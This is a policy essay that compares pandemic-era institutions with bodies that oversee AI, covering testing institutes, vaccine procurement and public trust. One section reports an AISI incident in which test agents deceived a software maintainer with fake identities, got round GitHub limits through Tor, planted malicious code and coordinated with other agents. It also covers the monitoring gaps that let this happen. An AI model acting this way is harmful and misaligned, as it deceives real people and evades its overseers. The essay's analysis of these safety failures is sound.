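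Its pay is also lower. When the office first recruited technology specialists in 2024, it offered fixed-term contracts with basic salaries starting at roughly €4,000 a month, before allowances. In 2025 it put out a tender worth about €9 million for contractors to help it assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Hiring contractors was probably the quickest way to prepare for August 2026, when its enforcement powers began. But as Mazzucato and Kattel warned about outsourcing in general, the office will need enough experts of its own to notice if a contractor's tests are poor.

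Japan and South Korea, which both had low death rates early in the pandemic, started with much smaller institutes. Japan's opened in February 2024 inside a government technology agency and had about 30 staff at the end of 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government set a long-term goal of 200, to match Britain. South Korea's opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute, with plans for about 30 staff. Singapore put its institute in a university research centre that it had founded in 2022 with S$50 million.

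South Korea's disease agency, with its 1,476 posts, was about 50 times the size planned for its AI institute. Some difference is to be expected, because the disease agency also has to run quarantine stations and vaccination programmes. But South Korea could reassign little of its pandemic expertise to AI, since a virologist who can check a commercial test kit has no particular advantage in judging whether a model can write malicious software. The habit of funding a specialist agency properly after a bad experience might carry over, but the country has not yet had an AI crisis comparable to its MERS outbreak.

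Small institutes can share testing methods and software. A network of ten members, including the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United States, completed its first guidance on testing methods in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Several national institutes also use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. AISI has also become a model for other countries. Leung went to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the following year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Shared software saves a small institute from writing its own, but the institute still needs people who can design a test for a new danger and interpret an odd result.

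### AISI's own accident

AISI had the staff, money and computers, and still had a serious accident in its laboratory. In July 2026, it was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It gave the agents access to the open internet, because a real attacker would have it, and switched off some filters that normally block harmful requests. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems.

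The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published a week later, disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported that AISI counted 19 such actions and traced 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

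One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project hosted on GitHub. It used fake identities to persuade the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the code, and it got around restrictions on GitHub by using Tor, a network that hides a user's location. It also sent files to people and their coding tools to get them to run malicious code, and planted code where it expected other AI systems to find and run it. Another agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Other agents found and used these messages.

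AISI does not think anyone came to harm. It could not tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. AISI had given these agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of their test, unlike the models that escaped from one at OpenAI the same month.

The causes lay mostly in laboratory practice. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people. The challenge was nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards more inventive methods. The monitoring system was not designed to watch the test while it ran, so AISI learned of the agents' behaviour from its data traffic. The testers had not seen a model this persistent before, but watching a dangerous experiment as it runs is a basic precaution.

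The accident resembles the failure of the CDC's test kits. In both cases, a well-staffed technical agency understood its subject but made a mistake running its own laboratory. The CDC's mistake was arguably worse, because the agency had a warning before it shipped the kits. AISI's mistake could have been more dangerous, because an agent, unlike a failed test kit, can keep looking for new people to deceive until somebody stops it.

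AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing about two months later. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes it had made by then, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre:

- Testers must justify giving agents internet access, which had been the default.
- A monitoring system watches each test as it runs and can block actions outside the task.
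- Test designers assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its instructions, and limit what it can do in advance.

These precautions may make the results less realistic. Testing an agent without internet access cannot show how well it would attack a real company, so a very safe test might miss the ability testers are looking for. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses face a similar conflict, and over decades they have developed graded levels of containment for different germs. AI testers are only starting to develop an equivalent, and AISI called its changes the first phase of the work.

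The two-month pause was also risky because new models kept coming out. If AISI had been the only body able to run such tests, no independent tester could have checked the most dangerous cyber abilities of a model released in those weeks. American states discovered in February 2020 that a government that depends on one testing laboratory needs a plan for when that laboratory has to close.

### Good tests are expensive

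In July 2026, AISI warned that tests that use little computing power can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Agents often do better on cyber tasks with more computing power, so any estimate of risk depends on how much the tester allows. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

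Repeating a test also costs money, and testers can miss rare behaviour if they don't repeat a test often enough. In AISI's accident, agents misbehaved in about 8% of 122 runs. At that rate, AISI would have had about a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong in 10 runs. An agency with excellent researchers but a small budget can therefore still give false reassurance. For this reason, CAISI's $10 million budget seems a more serious problem than its lack of a permanent director, which the government could fix with one good appointment.

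### Could private testers do the work?

Some writers doubt that governments should try to build all this expertise themselves. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused their models. Several private bodies could compete, each with its own methods.

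South Korea's tests are a good precedent for part of this. Private companies made the kits far faster than the government could have, and the United States lost weeks by relying on one public laboratory. Private testers may also find it easier to pay competitive salaries and hire quickly.

But South Korea could trust private kits because a public laboratory checked them. Under Ball's plan, developers would choose their certifier and might prefer a lenient one. He includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, but a government still needs people who can tell a thorough examination from a superficial one. It might need fewer experts than AISI has, but they would have to be just as good, because they would be judging other experts' work.

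### Whether anybody listens

AISI has had unusually direct access to the top of government. Its first advisory board in 2023 included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. Until September 2026, Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so the person who oversaw its technical work could explain the results to him herself. When she stepped back, the government said only that it would appoint a new adviser "in due course". De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) addressed the prime minister directly at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

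SAGE's experience shows that experts can have access to government without influencing it. Also, if one person holds both roles and is wrong, the prime minister may not hear from anyone who disagrees. A government can reduce this risk by also consulting university researchers and foreign institutes.

Ministers show some sign of having taken AISI's accident and similar incidents seriously. In October, the British government announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) acknowledges that a major incident could spread faster and further than the incidents governments are used to, and that dealing with one would take "new expertise and capabilities".

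Government experts on AI also have to persuade companies as well as ministers. The government could close schools itself when SAGE recommended it, but it relies on the developer to fix a dangerous weakness that AISI finds in an unreleased model. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in such models, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Companies have good reason to want to know about these, but less reason to welcome advice to delay a profitable model for several months, and AISI's experts cannot force them to delay it.

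## Does fast pandemic procurement carry over to AI?

AI agencies need to buy computing power, secure places to run dangerous tests, and the help of outside specialists, and they may need these within weeks of a new model's release. Governments usually buy slowly because they have to treat sellers fairly and account for the money. In 2020, Britain and the United States bought vaccines quickly, and British ministers now cite that success as a model for AI. But Britain also bought protective equipment quickly that year and wasted about two-thirds of the money.

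### How Britain bought vaccines

Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, set up the Vaccine Taskforce in spring 2020 as a team separate from the health department. Its first civil servants worked in the business department and knew little about the drug industry, so Vallance chaired a board of outside experts to advise them. Horti reported in *Government launches vaccine taskforce* (2020) that Vallance and Jonathan Van-Tam, the deputy chief medical officer, were leading the taskforce when the government announced it on 17 April.

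Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor who sat on Vallance's board, became the taskforce's chair on 16 May and stayed until December. Bingham (2025), in *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*, told the COVID-19 inquiry that her conditions for accepting the unpaid job included a direct line to the prime minister, rapid decisions, a dedicated budget and a six-month term. She recruited the industry experts, while the director general, Nick Elliott, who had come from defence procurement, dealt with the rest of government.

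In June, Bingham wrote seven goals for the taskforce, each with a page of measurable targets. The first was to secure a range of vaccines that could protect high-priority groups by the first half of 2021. Anybody could check progress by counting contracts and doses.

The taskforce still had to write a full business case for each investment, but got a decision sooner. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) found that the business department had cut the time for approving large investments from four weeks to between seven and nine days. Contracts worth more than £150 million then went to a new panel of four ministers, who could consider them together. By December, the taskforce had about 202 full-time staff, 80 of them from outside the civil service.

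The Treasury agreed a £5.2 billion budget for the taskforce. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023) dates this to July 2020, but the auditors date it to September, when the Treasury also raised the department's spending limit. If the auditors are right, the taskforce had outline deals for five of its seven vaccines before it had its full budget or the higher limit, so neither can explain its early speed. That speed probably owed more to its staff's industry contacts and the prime minister's support.

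### Seven bets

About 190 possible vaccines were in development worldwide in April 2020. The taskforce first ruled out any that could not start clinical trials that year, which left about 50. It narrowed these to 23 based on the likely immune response and whether each company could deliver what it promised, then chose 12 for detailed checks. By mid-November it had struck deals for seven.

The taskforce's advisers put the chance that any one vaccine would prove safe and effective at 5% to 10%. If each vaccine's success was independent, buying seven would give a 30% to 52% chance of at least one success. But vaccines that use the same technology may all fail for the same reason, so the taskforce spread its orders across four technologies.

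The government also paid before it knew which vaccines worked, so that companies could start production early. The first five contracts covered 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, of which the government agreed to pay £914 million upfront. Only one promised a full refund of the upfront payment if the regulator rejected the vaccine. Four of the five put no limit on what the government might have to pay if people successfully sued the companies over side effects.

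The regulator approved the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December 2020, and vaccination began six days later. All seven vaccines had gained approval by the end of 2022, so the taskforce had greatly underestimated their chances. Britain needed only three for its first campaign. It cancelled one order, reduced two others and gave one vaccine away. It also spent £127 million on a manufacturing centre that it never needed for COVID-19 vaccines. This spending was insurance, and would have looked like good value if the first three vaccines had failed.

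By the end of October 2021, 85% of adults in England had received two doses, according to the National Audit Office's *The roll-out of the COVID-19 vaccine in England*. The health service had wasted only 4% of doses, though it had initially planned for 15% to 20%. The auditors judged the programme to be value for money, a verdict that the King's Fund's *The Covid-19 vaccination programme* (2022) noted they rarely give.

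The taskforce was only one reason for the success. Hallett, the inquiry's chair, praised its work in *Module 4 Chair's Statement* but also credited decades of earlier research, Britain's network for clinical trials and a flexible medicines regulator. She cited an estimate that the vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023. That figure measures the benefit of having the vaccines at all, and many of those people would still have been saved if the government had bought them a few months later.

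The same government was slower to provide drugs for people whom vaccines could not protect, such as those with weak immune systems. Clinically Vulnerable Families, a group representing people at high risk, argued in its closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the drugs programme had been slower and more bureaucratic than the vaccine one. The group is an advocate, but the auditors' report gives its claim some support. The taskforce's business case originally included £300 million for manufacturing antibody treatments, and the approved version left it out. Britain could buy quickly when ministers gave something the highest priority, which they did for very few things.

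### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, the day before Bingham took up her post. The health and defence departments ran it jointly, with Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, as scientific lead. It aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, put the programme's spending commitments at about $13 billion by the end of 2020. The programme supported six vaccines, and it too paid for manufacturing before trials had finished.

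Warp Speed could also draw on the defence department's powers and staff. The Defense Production Act allowed officials to make suppliers put certain orders first, and they used it for 18 supply contracts. Army engineers oversaw factory expansions, and officials asked for 16 defence staff to fill in as quality inspectors at two plants that had not yet hired enough people.

Regulators authorised two of the six vaccines in December 2020, each about 95% effective. By 31 January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the goal. Slaoui had predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, but a manufacturing consultant told WGCU (2021) that the companies could never have made that many by then. A countable goal lets outsiders measure how far a programme has fallen short, even though it does not guarantee success.

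Both programmes used outside experts, backed several candidates and paid early, which is some evidence that these methods work. But both governments were rich, and they bought from many of the same companies, which had strong commercial reasons to hurry. The EU is a more useful comparison because it was also rich and dealt with the same companies, but organised its buying differently.

### The EU's joint purchase

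The European Commission negotiated for all 27 EU countries together. This spared small countries from outbidding large ones, but it meant that many governments had to agree on what to buy. The British government's review of the taskforce compares when each buyer signed with the main companies.

| Vaccine | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | 17 May 2020 | 20 May 2020 | 14 August 2020 |
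| Pfizer-BioNTech | 20 July 2020 | 22 July 2020 | 11 November 2020 |
| Moderna | 30 November 2020 | 11 August 2020 | 25 November 2020 |

The table overstates Britain's lead over the EU. Its British dates for the AstraZeneca and Pfizer vaccines are for outline agreements. Britain did not sign its full supply contract with AstraZeneca until 28 August, two weeks after the date given for the EU, and it signed its full contract with Pfizer in October, only about a month before the EU's date. For Moderna, the table's date for the EU is slightly earlier than Britain's, although another table in the same review dates Britain's deal to 16 November.

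EU countries began vaccinating on 27 December 2020, less than three weeks after Britain, but they had far fewer doses per person in the first months of 2021. They later caught up, and the Commission announced on 31 August 2021 that 70% of EU adults were fully vaccinated. The delay was still harmful, because the winter of 2020–21 was one of the deadliest periods of the pandemic. A delay of a few months may be just as harmful in AI oversight, because models change quickly.

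### Protective equipment and the priority lane

Britain entered the pandemic with too few masks, gowns and gloves, and had to buy more while other countries were doing the same. Prices rose daily, and officials received far more offers than they could check. They set up a High Priority Lane for offers referred by ministers, members of parliament and other well-connected people.

The National Audit Office reported in November 2020 that 47 of 493 suppliers in the lane had won contracts, compared with 104 of 14,892 outside it. Suppliers in the lane were about 14 times as likely to succeed. Some of the gap could reflect better offers, if the people making referrals knew which companies were reliable. But the High Court ruled in 2022 that the lane was unlawful, as Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 5 report* notes. The judge thought the two companies at issue would probably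 have won contracts anyway.

Hallett's *Module 5 Report* (2026) found no evidence of corruption by ministers or officials, but it found that some suppliers had received favourable treatment. It concluded that Britain had bought about £14.9 billion of protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it. According to Courthouse News' *UK entered pandemic unprepared and wasted billions, Covid inquiry finds*, PPE Medpro won contracts worth more than £200 million after a referral through the lane, and a criminal investigation continues. Hallett has withheld her chapter on the company until any criminal proceedings end.

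Favouritism accounts for only part of the waste. Buyers could not easily find out how much equipment hospitals had or how fast they were using it, so they could not tell when to stop ordering. They also lacked an adequate guide to the equipment's complicated safety standards. Hallett accepts that buyers eventually obtained equipment at the speed and scale the crisis demanded.

### Why one purchase went better

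The vaccine buyers relied on personal contacts too. Bingham was appointed without an open competition. She had been at university with the prime minister, and her husband was a Treasury minister. Her deputy, Clive Dix, had run two companies in which she had invested. Judged by these connections alone, the vaccine buying looks no better than the priority lane.

However, officials examined Bingham's business interests before she started, and she gave up two outside roles. Her investment firm agreed not to invest in COVID-19 vaccine companies while she was chair, and a public fund it managed stopped trading vaccine shares until a year after she left. By December 2020, 38 people in the taskforce had registered at least one conflict of interest.

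The taskforce also had an easier market. Its specialists could examine a few dozen serious candidates, and an independent regulator had to approve each vaccine before anyone outside a trial received it. The equipment buyers faced about 15,000 offers and often had to judge goods from unfamiliar suppliers without expert help.

The vaccine purchase also had weaknesses. The taskforce did not score its candidates on a common scale, which made it harder for auditors to compare how it chose them. Public Health England complained that some of the taskforce's senior groups lacked people who had run vaccination programmes, and the health service did not get a regular seat on the taskforce's main board until September 2020. These problems were modest compared with £10 billion of waste. The vaccine purchase probably went better mainly because its buyers understood what they were buying.

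### Britain's two AI taskforces

Britain first applied the vaccine model to AI in April 2023, when it announced a taskforce with £100 million to research AI safety and advise ministers. The taskforce's first progress report called it a "startup inside government", according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. Like the Vaccine Taskforce, it had an investor as chair and a civil servant as director. The chair was Ian Hogarth, and the director was Ollie Ilott, who had led the Cabinet Office's COVID-19 strategy team in the first year of the pandemic.

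The Frontier AI Taskforce had about a fiftieth of the vaccine programme's initial budget and no product to deliver. It recruited technical experts quickly and became AISI in November 2023. Its record is the best evidence that one part of the vaccine model works for AI, namely that an outside chair with political backing can start a specialist organisation much faster than a department normally would.

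On 24 July 2026, Andy Burnham's government launched a second AI taskforce, with Vallance as chair. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) cites the Vaccine Taskforce as proof of what an "empowered unit" can do when it answers to the prime minister. It also calls Vallance "best known for his leadership of the Vaccines Taskforce" and credits him with delivering Britain's vaccination programme.

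That description gives Vallance too much credit. He had the idea for the taskforce, jointly led it for its first month and continued to chair its advisory board. Bingham chaired the taskforce when it struck all seven deals, although the first came on her second day and must have been largely complete when she arrived. The health service ran the vaccinations in England. This matters to anyone copying the model, because Vallance himself saw in 2020 that scientific advice was not enough and agreed that people with industry experience should take charge.

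| | Vaccine Taskforce (2020) | Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) | AI Taskforce (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Buy vaccines to protect high-priority groups by mid-2021 | Research AI safety and advise government | Improve public services, raise growth and spread the use of AI |
| Money | £5.2 billion at first | £100 million | No budget in the launch announcement |
| Chair | Biotechnology investor | Technology investor | Former chief scientific adviser and science minister |
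| What became of it | Closed in September 2022 | Became AISI | Still running |

The 2026 taskforce has a direct line to the prime minister, but the announcement gave it no numerical target or deadline. Coleman and Lawrence argue in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that it also needs a ring-fenced budget, quick ministerial approval and permission to make bets that may fail. They want its single aim to be securing Britain's long-term access to advanced AI, and warn that it will have failed if it only gets civil servants to use AI a little more. The Institute for Government's *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities* (2026), a comment on Burnham's plans, warns of an "uphill battle to overcome taskforce scepticism".

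Some of the people have carried over from the pandemic to AI, including Vallance and Ilott. The government chose Ilott in August to lead the new taskforce's staff, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). A country with a few officials like these can reuse what they learned.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An emergency vaccine procurement team can hand over to a routine service and disband once enough people have had their doses. The United States dissolved its vaccine partnership at the end of 2021, a handover that GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) examined, and Britain moved vaccine supply to its health security agency in October 2022. AI oversight has no comparable end point, because each new model needs fresh tests and older models remain in use.

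People also can't work at an emergency pace indefinitely. In a paper published by the inquiry, the Vaccine Task Force (2025) wrote that its pace "will be difficult to replicate in peacetime". It recommended a permanent agency to maintain the government's links with the vaccine industry. Hallett has likewise warned against letting the capabilities of 2020 decline. AI oversight needs this sort of permanent organisation more than it needs six months of emergency work.

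Backing several options at once works less well for AI oversight. The Vaccine Taskforce needed only one success, so each extra vaccine improved its chances, but a testing agency has to catch every seriously dangerous model. If 20 such models appear and the agency has a 95% chance of recognising the danger in each, its chance of catching all 20 is about 36%. Backing several testing methods would help, since one may catch what another misses. A government could also fund several lines of safety research in the hope that one succeeds, but neither approach would make up for leaving some models untested.

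Vaccine companies and governments also wanted much the same thing. A company earned money by delivering a vaccine that worked, and early payments helped it deliver sooner. An AI company can earn money from a model whether or not a government has examined it, so a large order for its products gives it no particular reason to cooperate with testers.

The 2026 taskforce's remit adds to the difficulty because growth and the use of AI in public services are easier to measure than safety, so a taskforce under pressure to show results has reason to favour them. Under the same announcement, responsibility for AISI moved to the prime minister's office, where the taskforce sits. This brings AISI's findings closer to the prime minister, but it also means that AI is tested for danger in the same office that promotes its use. In 2020, the taskforce that bought vaccines and the regulator that approved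 them were separate bodies under different departments. A similar separation would make it easier for AISI to report a serious fault in a model that the taskforce had just persuaded hospitals to use.

### What AI agencies need to buy

Auditors have figures on how long vaccine approvals took, but there seem to be no comparable published figures on how long AI agencies take to buy things. Saving nearly three weeks, as the vaccine buyers did, would be valuable to an agency that has only a few weeks to examine a model before its release. The available evidence is indirect and varies with what the agency is buying.

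An agency can rent computing power from a cloud company quickly, but machines under government control, which it may want for its most sensitive work, take much longer to build. Britain announced the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in September 2023, and the full machine opened in July 2025. A larger one in Edinburgh was promised £800 million in 2023, lost that funding after a change of government in 2024, and won up to £750 million in 2025. The vaccine budget had no such interruption. Coleman and Lawrence add that connecting a data centre to the electricity grid takes ten months longer in Britain than in America, a delay that faster spending approval would not shorten.

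Governments mostly can't buy access to unreleased models. AISI gets access because developers value its work, and the US government can take it away, as it did in June 2026 when export controls cut the institute off from Anthropic's newest models. Coleman and Lawrence suggest Britain could offer American companies good terms for building data centres in return for guaranteed access. Such a deal would resemble the vaccine contracts, in which Britain offered money, clinical trials and help with manufacturing. It would take far longer to arrange than a test, so Britain would have to negotiate it well before it needed to examine a particular model.

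AISI resumed most of its testing about two months after its accident in July 2026, which shows that it can improve its secure facilities fairly quickly. An agency could avoid some of this delay by keeping a second secure site ready, but it would have to accept that the site might stand idle, as some of Britain's vaccine factories did.

Governments are most likely to repeat the mistakes of the priority lane when they hire outside testers. A government in a hurry may have to choose among many companies that claim they can test AI, with few agreed standards for judging them. The field is also small, and most of the experts know each other. Some of them will have worked for the developers or own shares in them. The checks on Bingham's interests would be worth copying here.

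It would also help to choose the testers before an emergency. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that Hallett's inquiry recommended a pool of officials trained in emergency buying, with yearly refresher courses. An AI agency could train its buyers in the same way and agree contracts in advance with a few testers whose work its own experts have checked. It could then call on those testers within days of a worrying discovery.

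## Does public trust help a government govern AI?

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce could order doses, but people still had to turn up for their injections. Most pandemic measures depended on what millions of people did when no official was watching, such as whether they stayed at home with a cough or gave a contact tracer their friends' names. AI oversight depends much less on what the general public does, so public trust can help in fewer ways.

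### How trust worked in the pandemic

Someone who trusts the health ministry is more likely to believe that a vaccine is safe or that staying at home will save lives. Besley and Dray (2024), in *Trust and State Effectiveness*, argue that people who are convinced of a policy's merits comply more willingly, which makes the policy cheaper to carry out. If 95 of every 100 people isolate when told to, officials have five to chase, compared with 40 if 60 people isolate. *Trust as state capacity* (2022), a working paper on the same idea, found that countries with more trust in government were more likely to choose pandemic policies that relied on voluntary compliance.

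Trust in other people affects compliance differently from trust in government. Besley and Dann, of the London School of Economics, point out that everybody benefits from a lockdown but each person has to sacrifice something by staying at home, so people are tempted to leave that to others. People who expect their neighbours to follow the rules have more reason to follow them too, and the government needs fewer fines.

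Besley and Dann measured this kind of trust with a survey question on whether "most people can be trusted" or "you need to be very careful" in dealing with them. Countries with more trusting people tended to have lower excess mortality (P-scores) in 2020 and 2021. The same was true among 22 rich democracies, so the association does not just reflect the difference between rich and poor countries. It may partly reflect generous welfare systems, which the high-trust Nordic countries also have, since workers with good sick pay can afford to isolate whether or not they trust their neighbours.

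Death rates also can't show whether trust changed what people did. *Trust Predicts Compliance with COVID-19 Containment Policies* (Sarracino, Peroni and colleagues, 2022) used Google's data on people's movements to estimate how closely people in ten mostly European countries followed restrictions over time. It estimated trust from the sentiment of Twitter posts. When trust in other people rose, compliance tended to rise afterwards. The trust measure is weaker than the compliance measure, because Twitter users are not a cross-section of the public. The link between trust and vaccination in the *Lancet* study avoids this problem because it is based on ordinary surveys.

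People's ratings of their own behaviour can be misleading. Power (2023) used weekly surveys from Denmark's first lockdown, in which people recorded what they had done. Those who trusted institutions complied more. Those who trusted other people rated their own compliance slightly lower, but their records showed no clear difference, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Trust hardly makes us careless and complacent in crisis situations*.

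In Uganda, trust in government mattered much more than trust in fellow citizens. *Public trust, policing, and the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a phone experiment in which people heard messages about restrictions from different authorities. Messages from government officials won more support than those from religious authorities, traditional leaders or international charities. The researchers wrote in EGAP's *COVID-19 Governance Series* that trust in the police was especially important, arguably because the police enforced the rules. A general question about trust in government could fail to measure trust in the police.

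A government can also get cooperation without much trust. The Loop's *Coronavirus restrictions* notes that public trust was fairly low in Britain, yet most people obeyed the first lockdown, perhaps because they were afraid of the virus. Fear is less useful for persuading young, healthy people to isolate a year later.

### Singapore's broken promise

Singapore launched a contact-tracing app called TraceTogether in March 2020. It used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby, and the government promised to use the data only for contact tracing. By early January 2021, nearly 80% of residents had joined, using either the app or a small token they could carry.

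That month, a minister told parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under an existing law. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the app, said he had not thought of that law when he made the promise. Police had already used the data in a murder case. In February, parliament restricted police use to seven kinds of serious crime, which still allowed more police access than the government had promised.

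It is hard to tell how many people this put off, because the government was already planning to make the app or token compulsory in many public places. But it had given people good reason to doubt its next promise about their data. Grogan and Donald, two legal scholars at Middlesex University, note that Singapore also modified its app in response to privacy complaints, which encouraged people to use it. They credit New Zealand and Taiwan with scrutinising restrictions while they were in force, which allowed officials to adjust them and increased public confidence. Similar scrutiny in Singapore might have revealed the conflict with police powers before 80% of the population had signed up.

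### Where trust could matter for AI

If more people trust the government and another tenth of the population isolates when ill as a result, infections fall. The same rise in trust would not make a frontier developer hand over its next model, because developers respond more to laws, fines and commercial interest than to how the public feels about the government.

Trust matters more for reporting incidents, but there the government needs the trust of companies, their employees and outside security researchers. An engineer who has seen an agent break out of a test may keep quiet if her employer could learn of her report, and a company may do the same if its report to a safety agency could reach prosecutors. American aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, pilots have sent confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation regulator generally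 can't use the reports to punish them unless they involve an accident or a crime. An AI agency could make a similar promise, but it would first have to check whether the police or another agency could demand the reports, which Singapore's government failed to do.

Official warnings are the closest AI equivalent to the stay-at-home order. During a large cyberattack by AI agents, a government might need millions of people to install an update, switch off a device or ignore a convincing fake message from their bank, all within hours. Fear could help, as it did in Britain, but frightened people who do not trust the government may follow rumours instead. In 2020 people could see that hospitals were filling up, but they may not see a cyberattack until it reaches them, so they would depend more on what officials told them.

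Trust could also help a government win political support for AI rules and help its testing agency convince people that its results are sound. There is more evidence on both of these possibilities.

### How much people trust governments on AI

In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 3,605 Americans and 28,333 adults in 24 other countries how much they trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. Across the 25 countries, a median of 55% had "a lot" or "some" trust and 32% had little or none (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*).

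The polling company Ipsos (2025) surveyed 23,216 adults under 75 online in 30 countries. On average, 54% agreed with the statement "I trust the government of [country] to regulate AI responsibly".

| Country | Trust their country to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | Trust the government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Not surveyed | 81% |
| India | 89% | 65% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 76% |
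| Germany | 70% | 49% |
| Australia | 65% | 46% |
| Canada | 64% | 40% |
| UK (Great Britain in the Ipsos survey) | 57% | 39% |
| Hungary | 56% | 33% |
| South Korea | 55% | 46% |
| Sweden | 55% | 46% |
| United States | 44% | 31% |
| Japan | 41% | 32% |
| Argentina | 33% | 61% |
| Greece | 22% | Not surveyed |

The averages are almost identical, but the results for individual countries differ widely. Argentina is second from last in Pew's survey and well above average in the Ipsos one. Across the 21 countries in both surveys, the correlation between their results is only 0.32, and it falls to about zero without India and Indonesia. The wording may explain some of this, since people can trust their country's courts or regulators but not its current government. The samples also differ, because Pew used phone or face-to-face interviews in most countries, while the online Ipsos survey left out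 everyone without internet access. A ranking of countries from either survey alone is therefore unreliable, although both put the United States and Japan below average.

High trust does not necessarily mean people approve of how their country handles AI. India had the highest trust in Pew's survey, but fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI. Many were therefore probably expressing general confidence in their government. In most countries surveyed, people who supported the governing party were more likely to trust their country on AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and Republican-leaning voters trusted the country on AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning voters. A change of government could alter these figures without any change in regulation.

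However, trust in governments on AI does not simply follow general trust in them. In a 2023 OECD survey, about 46% of Australians, 43% of Swedes, 36% of Germans and 27% of Britons had high or moderately high trust in their national government. But in Pew's survey, Germany ranked first of these four countries on AI, and Britain ranked slightly ahead of Sweden. The American figures are more consistent. Pew's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* describes general trust in the US government as among the lowest in nearly seven decades, and the United States came last of the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey.

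Singapore came first in that survey four years after the TraceTogether affair, so the affair evidently did not destroy trust. Without an earlier survey on the same question, we can't tell whether it lowered trust.

### Can distrust help instead?

A government may not need trust to win support for AI rules, because people who distrust companies or officials may want stricter ones. In 2010, the economists Aghion, Algan, Cahuc and Shleifer found that countries with less trust tend to have more regulation. They argue that this is because people who expect businesses to cheat want the state to restrain them, even if they know the state is corrupt.

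Opinion on AI is consistent with this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a 2025 survey across the 50 US states in which 41% of people feared that the federal government would not go far enough in regulating AI, 27% feared that it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. In the Ipsos survey, 79% of Americans thought companies should have to disclose their use of AI, almost as many as in Singapore (83%), although Singaporeans were far more likely to trust their government to regulate AI.

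Trust may weaken the demand for rules. In 19 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Some of them may trust the regulator because they think AI needs little regulation.

But people can want rules without supporting the agency that has to enforce them. Americans trust AI companies about as little as they trust their government. Only 33% told Ipsos they trusted that companies using AI would protect their data. People who distrust both may prefer a rule whose effects they can see, such as a label on AI-generated pictures, to a testing programme whose results they have to take on faith. They may also oppose giving that programme more money or power.

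People's answers also depend on which kind of rule a survey question describes. Stanford HAI cites a 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google in which 58% of people worldwide thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41% thought it more important to use regulation to protect industries that AI might affect. Someone could reasonably choose the first option and still want the government to test frontier models for danger.

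Distrust can help get a law passed, so low trust is not a reason to expect weak AI rules. A testing agency needs trust more, because hardly anyone can repeat its tests.

### CAISSI goes quiet

The United States shows how an agency can lose credibility even if its tests are good. CAISI, the small Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, used to publish reports on what leading models could do. In June 2026, the Trump administration told it to stop (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, called it a pause while officials carried out a new executive order on AI. In November, the centre was still not publishing.

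Politicians from both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISSI's research be published where possible, arguing that it helped American developers compete. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary why the centre had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

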